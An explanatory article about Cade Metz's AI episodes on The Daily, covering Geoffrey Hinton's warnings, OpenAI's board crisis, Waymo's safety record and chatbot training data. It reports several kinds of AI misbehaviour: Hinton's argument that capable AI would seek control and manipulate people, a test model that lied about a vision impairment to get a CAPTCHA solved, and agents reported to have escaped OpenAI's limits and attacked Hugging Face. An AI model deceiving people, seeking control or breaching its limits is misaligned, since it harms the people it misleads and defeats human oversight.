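# Cade Metz on The Daily: explaining AI to a general audience

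## The podcast, the reporter and the episodes

*The Daily* is a New York Times news podcast in which a host usually interviews one of the newspaper's reporters about one story. It started in February 2017 and comes out each weekday morning, with other programmes on the same feed at weekends. Cade Metz, who covers artificial intelligence for the paper, has been a guest on at least five episodes about AI. The first, in May 2023, was about Geoffrey Hinton, a scientist who helped invent the technology behind today's chatbots and had begun to warn against it. Later episodes covered driverless taxis in San Francisco, the firing and return of Sam Altman as chief executive of OpenAI (the company that makes ChatGPT), the data AI systems learn from, and the huge sums Silicon Valley is spending on AI.

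The show's listeners come for general news rather than technology. MyPodcastData's *Explorez tous les épisodes du podcast The Daily* lists ten weekday episodes between 26 January and 6 February 2026, none of them about AI. Their subjects included a fatal shooting by federal agents in Minneapolis, tankers that secretly move oil, betting markets, layoffs at The Washington Post and women who could feel the surgery during caesarean sections. A reporter explaining chatbots to that audience has to start close to the basics.

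### How The Daily makes an episode

Michael Barbaro, the show's first host, described a working day almost hour by hour in an interview for Nieman Lab's column on the news business, *Newsonomics* (2017). The team arrived at about 9:30, sent someone to the newsroom's morning meeting, and by 10:15 sat down to choose the next day's story. Discussing how to tell it could take half an hour or two hours. They considered which reporter could do it and whether that reporter was free, what sound the producers could add to the reporter's voice, and what idea should come out of the story.

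Around midday the producers and Barbaro called the reporter. They drafted questions only after that call, Barbaro said, because reporters have so much information that the producers lack. He thought of the call as a brainstorm about what the story was and what its "big idea" might be. They usually recorded between 1 and 4 p.m., though on days of breaking news they could start as late as 9 p.m. On an ordinary day the team finished between 7 and 9 p.m.

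The conversation between colleagues that listeners hear is planned, and producers cut it afterwards. The reporter helps shape the story but does not have the final say on the edit. Barbaro told Nieman Lab that the team decided one evening to use a recording of Maggie Haberman, a White House reporter, singing in the studio before an interview. They deliberately waited until what Barbaro called "the very last possible moment" to tell her by text message.

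This was the routine in the show's first year, six years before Metz's Hinton episode, and some of it has surely changed. Barbaro now hosts with Rachel Abrams and Natalie Kitroeff. The show still advertises "twenty minutes a day", but the ten episodes from early 2026 ran from 22 to 37 minutes and averaged half an hour. Seven had a single guest and three had two.

Half an hour of talk comes to about 4,500 words, including the host's. Few news articles are that long, so a reporter on The Daily has plenty of room. But a listener cannot skim, look back at a definition or study a chart, so the reporter has to explain each technical term when it comes up and can use only a few of them in a story. The host's questions also shape the order. An article can put its most important fact first and its background near the end, while an interview for people new to a subject tends to start with the background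 and build from there.

Barbaro told Nieman Lab that the Times in print has a "tradition of omniscience" that doesn't suit audio, which calls for the "frailty and uncertainty of the human voice". This could be an advantage in covering AI, where experts disagree about most of the important questions, because a reporter can simply sound unsure. But it also makes the podcast rely more on one person. A written story can give a paragraph each to an optimist, a pessimist and someone who thinks both are hyping AI. On the podcast, the reporter has to speak for whichever of them the producers haven't recorded.

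The host can also press a reporter for an answer. The interviewer reminded Barbaro of a reporter who had ended a long answer with "So there's the question", and Barbaro had asked what the answer was. Newspaper articles often end on open questions, but readers can't interrupt to ask for the answer. According to Barbaro, Lisa Tobin, then the show's executive producer, also wanted an episode to explain something listeners had always wished someone would explain, leave them with a new idea, and make them feel something. Reporters are used to explaining things, but they are less often asked to make people feel something, and that request is not neutral when the story is about whether machines might escape human control.

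### Cade Metz

Before joining the Times, Metz was the US editor of The Register, a British science and technology news site, and then a senior staff writer at the magazine Wired. At the Times he covers AI, driverless cars, robotics and virtual reality. His first book, *Genius Makers* (2021), is about the researchers behind modern AI and the companies that hired them.

Metz had thought about how to reach a general audience before he had to do it on The Daily. In Gradient Dissent's *Cade Metz*, an interview on a podcast for people who work in machine learning, he said that partway into his book he had realised it was "a really dumb idea". Researchers would be angry if he strayed too far from their world, and other readers would put the book down if he stayed too close to it. Researchers also disagreed about their work, which some saw as just mathematics and others held to almost as a religion.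 He decided to write about who these people were, what they believed, and how their stories fitted together. This approach suits a podcast, where a character is much easier to follow than an algorithm. Of his five episodes, one is built around Hinton and another around Altman.

In the same interview, Metz complained about coverage of AI. He said that what had happened and what was possible were "way out of whack" in the public mind. He partly blamed the term "artificial intelligence" and partly blamed journalists who took executives at their word. As an example, he described his own mother, or his interviewer's, reading stories "even in the New York Times" and concluding that self-driving cars would be everywhere tomorrow. He wanted to separate what the technology could do now from what it might do later.

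Metz declined to say what might come. "My aim is not to judge," he told Gradient Dissent. One early reviewer had read *Genius Makers* as a case that human-level AI is possible, while the podcast's host, Lukas Biewald, had found the ending sceptical. Metz was pleased with both readings. That neutrality is respectable in a history, but it is harder to maintain in a half-hour interview with someone whose job is to ask for the answer. It gets harder still as the subject moves from what a company did last week to whether its product could one day be dangerous.

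A handful of terms carry most of his beat:

- A **neural network** is a computer system that learns a skill by adjusting many numerical connections as it works through examples.
- **Training data** is the text, images, sound or video that supplies those examples.
- **Generative AI** is AI that produces text, images, sound or code, as chatbots do.
- **Artificial general intelligence**, or AGI, is a loosely defined goal: a machine that can do most of what a human mind can do.
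- **Existential risk from AI** is the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

The first three describe things that exist. ChatGPT is a neural network that learned from an enormous body of training data and generates text. AGI is different because people disagree about what would qualify. In the Gradient Dissent interview, Metz defined it as a machine that can do "anything the human brain can do", a much higher standard than "most". People can agree about every existing system and still disagree about whether AGI is near. Metz called this "a religious argument" and noted that people with the same experience and standing in the field took opposite sides.

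### The five episodes

The Times publishes show notes with each episode of The Daily, including a short description, the guest's name and usually a reading list. The notes credit Metz on *The Godfather of A.I. Has Some Regrets* (2023), *Ready or Not, Driverless Cars Are Here*, *Inside the Coup at OpenAI* (2023), *A.I.'s Original Sin* and *Is There an A.I. Bubble?* (2025).

| Date | Episode | What the show notes set out to explain |
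|---|---|---|
| 30 May 2023 | *The Godfather of A.I. Has Some Regrets* | How to contain the risks of AI, and why one of its inventors has issued a sharp warning |
| August 2023 | *Ready or Not, Driverless Cars Are Here* | Are driverless cars a safe and interesting way to travel, or a nuisance that blocks traffic? |
| 22 November 2023 | *Inside the Coup at OpenAI* | What happened in five days at OpenAI, and what the fallout could mean for the technology |
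| 16 April 2024 | *A.I.'s Original Sin* | How the biggest technology companies bent and broke rules in the race to build AI |
| 20 November 2025 | *Is There an A.I. Bubble? And What if It Pops?* | Is the spending on AI justified, and why do the companies believe in it so fervently? |

The Hinton episode is the only one with a running time listed in podcast directories. It ran 39 minutes, longer than any of the ten weekday shows from early 2026. In the episode notes, Metz "speaks to Geoffrey Hinton" but is the only guest named, which suggests that listeners heard Hinton on tape during a conversation between Metz and the host.

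Show notes are written to attract listeners and don't record what Metz said, but they do show what kind of task he had in each episode. For the OpenAI story, he had to explain events that had barely ended. According to the notes, dated 22 November, the board brought Altman back "late last night", and The Daily promises to be ready by six in the morning. The producers therefore had a few hours at most to add the new ending, whatever they had already recorded.

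In *A.I.'s Original Sin*, by contrast, Metz explained his own findings from a Times investigation. The episode notes are correspondingly firm, with the assertion that the companies "bent and broke the rules from the start", whereas the notes on driverless cars present two opposing views as questions and leave them unanswered. An episode like the one on driverless cars better suits a reporter who would rather not judge.

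Three of the five episodes fall within a six-month period in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, and nineteen months separate the fourth from the fifth. The directories are patchy, which may explain some of that gap, and there may well be other episodes with Metz, especially in 2026. He has also appeared on The Headlines, a separate Times programme. StationLM's *Cade Metz*, an automated index of podcast guests, lists him in the 29 April 2026 edition, about the court case between Elon Musk and Altman.

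### Other reporters on AI

Someone other than Metz first introduced The Daily's audience to chatbots. *A Brief History of Podcasts Talking about A.I* (Myers, 2026) begins with the show's first demonstration of ChatGPT, in the episode "Did Artificial Intelligence Just Get Too Smart?" of 16 December 2022. That was more than five months before the Hinton episode, so regular listeners already knew of ChatGPT when they heard Hinton, one of the people whose ideas led to it, express regret.

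Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the paper, covered two of the biggest AI stories of the following years on The Daily. In *China Challenges Silicon Valley for A.I. Dominance* (3 February 2025), he discussed DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese start-up that had just sent financial markets into a panic. In *Can A.I. Already Do Your Job?* (18 February 2026), he discussed "vibecoding", which means getting an AI tool to write the code for a website or an app. He and Natalie Kitroeff built a website during the episode, and the show notes link to it.

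Mike Isaac, who covers technology companies from the San Francisco Bay Area, explained the race to hire AI researchers in The Daily's *Inside the A.I. Talent Wars*, on 25 August 2025. Some of the pay packages came to $250 million. In another episode, Karen Weise, also a Times correspondent, told the story of a county that was pushing back against the technology companies. That episode's reading list mentions data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs.

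These reporters' subjects overlap. Isaac's episode on hiring raised the fear that AI "could become the next big bubble", and Metz came on to discuss the same fear less than three months later. Metz had explained Altman's firing in 2023, but Isaac explained the lawsuit between Musk and Altman when it reached a jury in May 2026, in The Daily's 37-minute episode *The Courtroom Showdown Between Elon Musk and Sam Altman* (2026). Metz had discussed the case on The Headlines less than three weeks before.

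Any pattern has more to do with the two men's jobs than with their subjects. Roose is a columnist, so he can try a product on air and say what it is like. Metz is a news reporter, and the notes to his episodes say he describes what a scientist, a board of directors, the companies and Wall Street have done and believe. On this evidence, Roose would have been more useful to a listener who wanted to know how it feels to use AI, and Metz to one who wanted to know why its makers were frightened, quarrelling or spending so much.

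The Times also had a technology podcast in these years, *Hard Fork*, which Roose hosted with the journalist Casey Newton. Podnews' *A new home for Kevin Roose and Casey Newton* (2026) reported that the two agreed in September 2026 to join NPR, the American public radio network, for a new show called *Machine Gods*, starting in October.

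## Hinton's departure from Google and the explanation of AI risk

On 1 May 2023, Metz reported in the Times that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google and was warning about the dangers of AI. *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983* (Wright, 2026) gives the headline as "The Godfather of A.I. Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead". Hinton, then 75, gave interviews throughout the month. The Daily's episode came out on 30 May, four weeks after Metz's article. Judging by its published description, the episode presented Hinton's warning as part of a debate about how to contain AI's risks. Its reading list paired Metz's article with a Times piece on how people could use AI to spread disinformation.

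*‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) summarised the article on the day it appeared. Hinton expected fake text and images to spread until the average person could no longer tell what was true. He saw no easy way to stop "bad actors" from using AI for bad things, and he thought it might take over more than the "drudge work" in people's jobs. He also said companies shouldn't scale up the technology further until they understood whether they could control it.

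### A career spent on neural networks

Hinton started working on neural networks as a graduate student in Edinburgh in 1972, when most AI researchers thought they were a dead end. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown only that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections had strict limits. But other students told Hinton the two had proved the idea was nonsense, he recalled in an interview for the University of Edinburgh (2024). His supervisor kept urging him to switch to the rival approach of programming computers with symbols and logical rules. Hinton kept asking for another six months, though he said in the interview that the work ended up taking fifty years.

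He later helped introduce backpropagation, a method that works backwards from a network's error to calculate how to adjust each connection. Neural networks won over the field after a 2012 contest called the ImageNet Challenge, which On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI* describes for a general audience. Entrants trained their systems on millions of images sorted into thousands of categories, then had to classify new images. AlexNet, a neural network entered by two of Hinton's doctoral students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, did much better than the existing technology. Hinton told the University of Edinburgh that this was how "the dam broke", as large numbers of researchers switched to neural networks.

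Google bought the company Hinton had started with the two students for $44 million, and he worked there half time from 2013 to 2023. Sutskever, one of the students, later joined OpenAI, where he took part in Altman's firing. Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and won a Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, after the episode.

Hinton's warning was hard to dismiss as ignorance of the technology, and he had already been right that neural networks would learn when nearly everyone around him thought he was wrong. But his fifty years of getting them to work don't settle whether a very capable one would try to take control.

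### What Hinton warned about

Disinformation requires only fakes that are convincing and easy to make, so it is a danger even if machines never become smarter than people. Prakash could already point to several such fakes, including a picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket that had spread around the world. The Decoder (2023) reported that Hinton thought authoritarian regimes could benefit by "destroying truth" and manipulating elections.

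Hinton's concerns about misuse by bad actors covered weapons as well as propaganda. He thought Vladimir Putin would not hesitate to build highly intelligent robots to kill Ukrainians, according to WHYY's *4 dangers that most worry AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton*. He suggested an international agreement like the Chemical Weapons Convention as a first step. WHYY pointed out that such agreements can fail, since investigators found that chlorine and sarin attacks had probably taken place in Syria despite the convention.

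The possibility that AI systems might take control was newer to Hinton. In *The godfather of AI*, an interview for The Spectator that took place ten minutes after the Times broke the news, he told Lazarus (2023) that he had always ignored the idea that AI could wipe out humanity, but now thought there was a significant chance of it. Among the things that shocked him was PaLM, a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny.

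He had also come to think that computers might learn better than brains do. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections. Hinton put the technology behind ChatGPT at between 500 billion and a trillion, yet he thought GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. Also, if 10,000 copies of a digital network each train on different data, they can combine what they learn by exchanging the strengths of their connections. People can't do this because no two brains are wired the same way, so they have to explain things in words, which is slow.

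Hinton had long expected AI to take another 30 to 50 years to overtake people. By the end of May he thought it might take only five, he told Allyn in the NPR report *'The godfather of AI' sounds alarm about potential dangers of AI*.

To explain why a smarter machine would be hostile, Hinton relied on a separate argument about sub-goals, the intermediate steps towards a larger aim. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, an interview broadcast that November, he gave the example of a traveller who wants to get to the United States and so must first get to an airport. An AI system will be more useful if it can work out such steps itself. But more control helps with almost any goal, so a capable system would soon discover this sub-goal. It might then treat anyone who interfered as an obstacle.

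Hinton argued that keeping the system away from machinery would not be enough, because it could persuade people to act on its behalf. MIT Sloan's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that he made the same point at a conference two days after Metz's article. He said that a system that had read every novel and all of Machiavelli would be very good at manipulating people, who wouldn't realise what was happening.

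Hinton also gave Lazarus an argument from evolution. If there were several such systems, the one that made the most copies of itself would displace the others, and being nice to humans might not help it do so. He could think of only one case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother, and evolution had made the mother unable to bear the baby's crying. When Lazarus asked whether people could simply unplug a dangerous AI, Hinton smiled and paraphrased HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a joke that left the question open.

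Some of these steps are better supported than others. Copies of a network can share what they learn because of how computers work, and it is hard to deny that control helps with most goals. But it is conjecture that a system would seek control on a scale that mattered, and that people would fail to notice or correct it in time.

A short broadcast can easily leave out the argument altogether. Allyn played a clip of Hinton saying that machines smarter than people "might get bad motives and take control". Allyn then said Hinton wasn't talking about a robot invasion of the White House, but about something more like sophisticated disinformation campaigns. This replaced a warning about machines' motives with one about people misusing machines. Hinton told WNYC Studios that bad actors and machines with their own sub-goals were distinct worries with "quite different solutions", though he had blurred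 them himself in early May, when he asked the BBC to imagine Putin giving robots the ability to create sub-goals.

### LeCun's objection

LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, thought Hinton was wrong. The day after the Daily episode, Fortune described the disagreement and quoted an article that LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had co-written four years earlier. LeCun argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two went together in our evolution as primates. He considered intelligence an adaptation, like horns or sharp claws, and thought it no more creates a desire for power than they do.

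Hinton's sub-goal argument is a direct answer because it doesn't depend on any such desire. He told WNYC Studios that a chess program has no ego that wants to win, but its makers have wired it up to try to win. A machine could likewise seek control only because control helped it achieve another goal.

LeCun also argues that researchers understand their models well enough to rule out large, dark surprises. Wright, who calls him the "anti Hinton", replies that the field has been full of surprises. Language models developed unplanned abilities to write computer code and infer what other people were thinking. In one early test, a model pursuing a goal people had given it hired a worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, a lie it came up with itself.

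So Hinton has the stronger argument about horns. This doesn't make a takeover likely, since researchers who catch a model lying in a test are still in charge. The two men were also closer on policy in 2023 than their reputations suggest. LeCun rejected calls to slow research because he thought a slowdown would only reduce the knowledge people need to make AI safer. Hinton had declined to sign an open letter asking for a pause, and in the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* he said he expected many more benefits than risks in the short term. "I don't think we should stop developing this stuff," he added.

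The Daily's description of its episode refers to a debate about how to contain AI's risks, which assumes the risks exist. LeCun disputed that AI posed a risk of extinction, but the description names nobody who held his view.

### A pioneer with regrets

The episode was titled *The Godfather of A.I. Has Some Regrets*. Metz's article had been careful to say of Hinton that "a part of him" regretted his life's work, as quoted in McNicoll's *Geoffrey Hinton*. Other journalists soon dropped the qualification. The headline on Prakash's report said that Hinton "regrets his life's work", and the BBC wrote that he now regretted it.

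Hinton objected almost at once to how his regrets were reported. The blogger paserbyp (2023) reposted questions and answers from Hinton's conference appearance of 3 May. Asked about his regrets, Hinton said that the Times reporter had "tried very hard" to get him to say he had some, and that he had eventually conceded "slight regrets", which the reporting turned into regrets. He thought it had been perfectly reasonable to study neural networks in the 1970s and 1980s, because nobody could have foreseen where they would lead. He also told Lazarus that the decision might turn out to have been unfortunate, but that it was wise at the time.

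The Daily chose its title nearly four weeks after Hinton had complained about the word "regrets". "Some regrets" is close to "slight regrets", and a title is too short to explain his distinction between a bad decision and a bad outcome. But the title still focuses on his feelings, when he wanted to talk about the machines. Remorse had become the standard way to tell this story. The day after the episode, Fortune put "regrets over his life's work" in a headline about Bengio, though the word he used in the article was "lost".

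Explaining AI risk through a person makes sense because listeners want to know why someone changed his mind. Hinton told Lazarus that for 49 of his 50 years in the field, he had believed brains were better than the machines he was building. Explaining what changed in the fiftieth year introduces at least the start of the technical argument.

Wright is an example of how this can affect a reader. He had interviewed Hinton in 1983 and assumed, like most people in the field, that humans would have to explain the meanings of words to a computer. The Times story about Hinton's resignation made him curious, so he reread his old article and watched a lecture Hinton had given in 2018. He learned from the lecture that a language model develops its own way of representing meaning as it learns to predict the next word, without being given definitions. These systems are hard to predict partly because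 nobody wrote down what they learn.

A listener who hears only Hinton's life story learns mostly that an eminent man is worried. That is limited evidence, because LeCun is eminent too and isn't worried. Choosing between their views means looking beyond biography to sub-goals, what engineers can detect inside a network, and how quickly the systems are improving.

The format can also make Hinton look more alone in his worry, and more responsible for AI, than he was. In the interview with WNYC Studios, he called himself a "latecomer" to worrying about the risks and said that other people had talked about them much more. He told Zhao (2025) that giving one person the credit is almost always misleading in science, and that without him AI would have arrived perhaps a week or two later. If so, his regret has very little to do with how dangerous AI is.

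### Why Hinton left

Hinton also disputed Metz's account of his motive. On the day of the article, he wrote on Twitter, "Cade Metz implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google." He said he had actually left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, which he said had "acted very responsibly". Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023) reproduced the post, and DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported his denial the day after he posted it.

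Hinton objected to what Metz had implied, though Metz did include his praise for Google. According to Prakash, Hinton told the Times that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology. The two accounts of why he resigned are also similar, since someone who wants to speak without weighing his employer's interests wants, among other things, to be free to criticise it. But resigning to accuse Google would have made Hinton a whistleblower, and he was saying he had no accusation to make.

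Hinton soon gave his age as another reason, telling the BBC, "I'm 75, so it's time to retire." He gave Lazarus three reasons: he was finding technical work harder, his praise of Google would be more credible from outside, and people who work for an organisation censor themselves even when it doesn't ask them to. When he spoke to the University of Edinburgh in June 2024, age was the only reason he gave for leaving. He said he left "because I was old" and used the opportunity to warn people. He had focused on the existential threat because people already recognised the other threats, while many dismissed that one as science fiction.

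These statements are compatible, and since he mentioned his age in the first week, the 2024 version was not an afterthought. But they make the resignation weaker evidence of how strongly he believes his warning, because someone who is retiring anyway gives up much less than someone who leaves a job he wants. The argument about sub-goals is unaffected, but a listener who was impressed mainly by the sacrifice should be somewhat less impressed.

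Broadcasters and magazines tended to present Hinton's departure as a sacrifice. On the Media's presenter, Brooke Gladstone, supplies the motive herself, saying that Hinton left "specifically so that he could", and a recording of Hinton finishes her sentence with "blow the whistle". Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* describes him as unable to continue his work once he had decided that AI might be pushing humanity to the brink.

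### Hinton's views in 2025 and 2026

Hinton became more worried after the episode. In his conversation with Zhao at the end of 2025, he said AI was advancing faster than he had expected and that humanity might not have time to learn how to live safely with machines much smarter than itself.

Hinton's best-known estimate is a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked it as "not grounded on science" and said all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the reply Hinton gave in The Guardian the following month. Hinton said that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus after hearing it had a 10% chance of crashing.

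That is a good answer to anyone who thinks 10% is too small to matter, but not to Huang, who doubts the figure itself. Hinton's numbers have never been measurements. In May 2023 he at first refused to give Lazarus a number, then said that someone who understands very little about two alternatives should call it 50 per cent. He had better evidence when he told The Guardian that people had once dismissed the idea of rogue AI agents talking to each other as science fiction, "and it's all happened". By then, AI agents had escaped OpenAI's limits and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

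In 2023 Hinton kept saying that he had no solution to offer. But on the day The Guardian published its interview with him, he joined Bengio and hundreds of other scientists in an open letter calling for a new international organisation that would write rules for containing AI models capable of hacking and record when those limits fail.

Three weeks later he did make a specific prediction. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he told The Guardian, "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl." He meant an attack on energy systems that might temporarily take down power grids or the world's financial system, but from which people would recover. He also said that humanity might have been better off never developing AI, though he denied being a doomer. He had already told WNYC Studios in November 2023 that such a view was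 "not unreasonable", so this was less of a change than it sounded.

Hinton's attitude to slowing AI development has changed. In May 2023 he thought a pause was hopeless because China would carry on and take the lead. In *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), a Channel 4 News interview from November 2026, he was firmly in favour of slowing down. He still saw a "significant chance" of extinction, and thought people were putting far too little effort into preventing it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, argues that it should press on in case China gets there first. Hinton was glad that the company warned about the dangers, but that argument no longer convinced him.

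## Explaining the companies and the race between them

Metz's other four episodes are about companies, and some of what they covered is easier to check than Hinton's forecast of an AI takeover. Anyone can now look up how often robotaxis crash or who sits on OpenAI's board.

### Driverless cars in San Francisco

In August 2023, state regulators voted to let driverless taxis run around the clock in San Francisco. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, then began charging the public for rides. According to the reading list from The Daily, local officials worried that the state had been too eager. The episode's description presented the cars as either a safe way to travel or a "traffic-blocking disaster waiting to happen".

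Both views can be true. A driverless car that can't handle a situation may stop, which is often safe for its passengers but infuriating for everyone behind it. Crash figures therefore can't show whether the complaint about traffic is justified, and the city, not the state, has to deal with the blocked street.

Evidence now suggests that driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, compared Waymo's record over roughly 50 million miles with that of human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. The results were less favourable in some places, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin. Waymo's own claim, reported in Carscoops'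 *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026), is more favourable, but the company has a commercial interest in it.

A low crash rate can still hide a particular fault. In October 2025, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars going around a stopped school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo said it had updated the software on all affected cars by 17 November 2025. But Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 the regulator opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had worked. The inquiry is not a finding against Waymo, which says it has had no citations since March.

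Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. These incidents would therefore not count towards a crash rate, although most parents would want to know about them. The cars also share their software, so one fault can appear across the whole fleet, whereas a careless human driver affects only one car. The favourable view in the 2023 description has held up better on safety than the other view, but an average isn't enough to judge it by.

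### How OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman

The OpenAI episode covered five days in which the board of the best-known AI company fired its head and then took him back. Listeners first had to understand how the directors could fire him without asking Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. By 2019 its leaders needed far more money, so they created a for-profit subsidiary, capped the profits investors could take from it, and left the nonprofit's board in control. As Confino (2023) explains in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, the investors got no seats on the board and no say over who sat there, whereas shareholders in an ordinary company can vote out directors they disagree with. Under OpenAI's charter, the directors' "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Microsoft was an investor, but its chief executive,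 Satya Nadella, learned that the board had dismissed Altman one minute before the public did.

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over, while Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost his place as chairman and quit. That left four directors:

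- Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and Hinton's former student
- Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
- Helen Toner, from a security research centre at Georgetown University

Murati tried to bring Altman and Brockman back. By Monday the board had replaced her with Emmett Shear, who used to run the video site Twitch. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone else who wanted to leave OpenAI. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 750 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to quit unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman.

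The board gave way late on Tuesday. DW's *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023) names the new directors as Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only one of the four to stay on. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but did not rejoin the board. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on it.

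The directors could legally fire Altman, but they could not make his staff stay. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and, as Confino points out, could have withheld it. In their letter, employees wrote that the board had suggested that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission (CJR, *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry*, 2023). That position is coherent for a board whose first duty is to humanity, but it was unlikely to win over the employees.

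The board's reasons for acting were much less clear, and Metz had to discuss them while everyone was still guessing. Eight days after the episode, CJR reviewed the theories. Reuters had linked the firing to Q*, an internal system that could reportedly do basic maths without outside help, which some observers saw as a step towards AGI. Other sources soon cast doubt on that. There were also reports of a feud between Altman and Toner. She had written a paper that Altman considered too critical of OpenAI and too kind to its rival Anthropic, and he had allegedly tried to remove her from the board. Some observers thought the feud reflected a deeper disagreement, in which Altman wanted to raise money and move fast while Toner feared where that would lead. The Daily's reading list included a Times article about the feud and a board that was "already divided".

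Later evidence suggests that the directors had simply stopped believing what Altman told them. In March 2024, OpenAI published the conclusions of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The lawyers attributed his removal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, 9to5Mac (2024) reported. They also found that the board had acted in a hurry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal", in the words of OpenAI's summary.

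But trust and safety are hard to separate here, because some of the statements the directors came to doubt were about safety. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an account by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. In winter 2022, Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three contentious enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. They were also surprised that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he didn't benefit from it.

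In 2023 the directors were reluctant to explain any of this. At one meeting, Murati and other executives told them to explain the firing or resign within 30 minutes, or the executive team would leave. The board, which had accused its chief executive of lacking candour, would probably have done better to explain itself more openly.

Former colleagues made similar accusations under oath in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury*. RTÉ's *OpenAI chief Altman to take stand in Elon Musk trial* (2026) reports that Sutskever said he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying". Toner said there was "no one single cause", but a pattern that involved Altman's honesty and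 his resistance to oversight. Altman blamed misunderstandings and testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

Murati and Sutskever are persuasive witnesses because both had signed the letter calling for Altman's return, though Murati now runs her own AI company. Sutskever said he signed it to keep the company from being destroyed, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury didn't have to decide whom to believe, because it concluded in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and threw out the case, and Musk's lawyer promised to appeal, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

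The episode's account of OpenAI's structure is now out of date. In October 2025, the for-profit became a public benefit corporation, which has to consider its stated mission as well as its investors, and ordinary shares replaced the capped profits. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the nonprofit's stake at 26% and Microsoft's at roughly 27%. The nonprofit still appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. On paper, its board could probably dismiss Altman again, but he is now a member of it, and the other directors know that he was reinstated after the first dismissal.

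### The text that chatbots learn from

Building a chatbot takes money, computers and an enormous amount of text. Metz said on PBS NewsHour in December 2025 that the technology learns its skills by looking for patterns in vast amounts of data from across the internet (Bennett and Cuevas, 2025). It can learn only from its examples, and many facts and phrases are rare even in a large collection of text, so a company that wants to beat its rivals has a reason to keep gathering more.

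The same method explains why chatbots get things wrong. They can learn from bad data, but Metz added that they would make mistakes anyway, because they are "probability engines" that act on what they have seen before. This is a good explanation for a general audience because it takes only a few sentences and corrects the common idea that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database.

*A.I.'s Original Sin* was about how companies got their data. In its description of the episode, The Daily doesn't name the companies it accuses or the rules in question.

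In December 2023, about four months before the episode, Metz's employer, The New York Times, made a similar accusation in court when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the copying of millions of its articles to build ChatGPT. The episode's description doesn't mention the lawsuit, though Metz or the host may well have mentioned it on air. Listeners needed to know about it because the Times stands to gain if people come to see the copying as theft. That is a good reason to check Metz's findings against the companies' side of the case, though it doesn't mean his findings are wrong.

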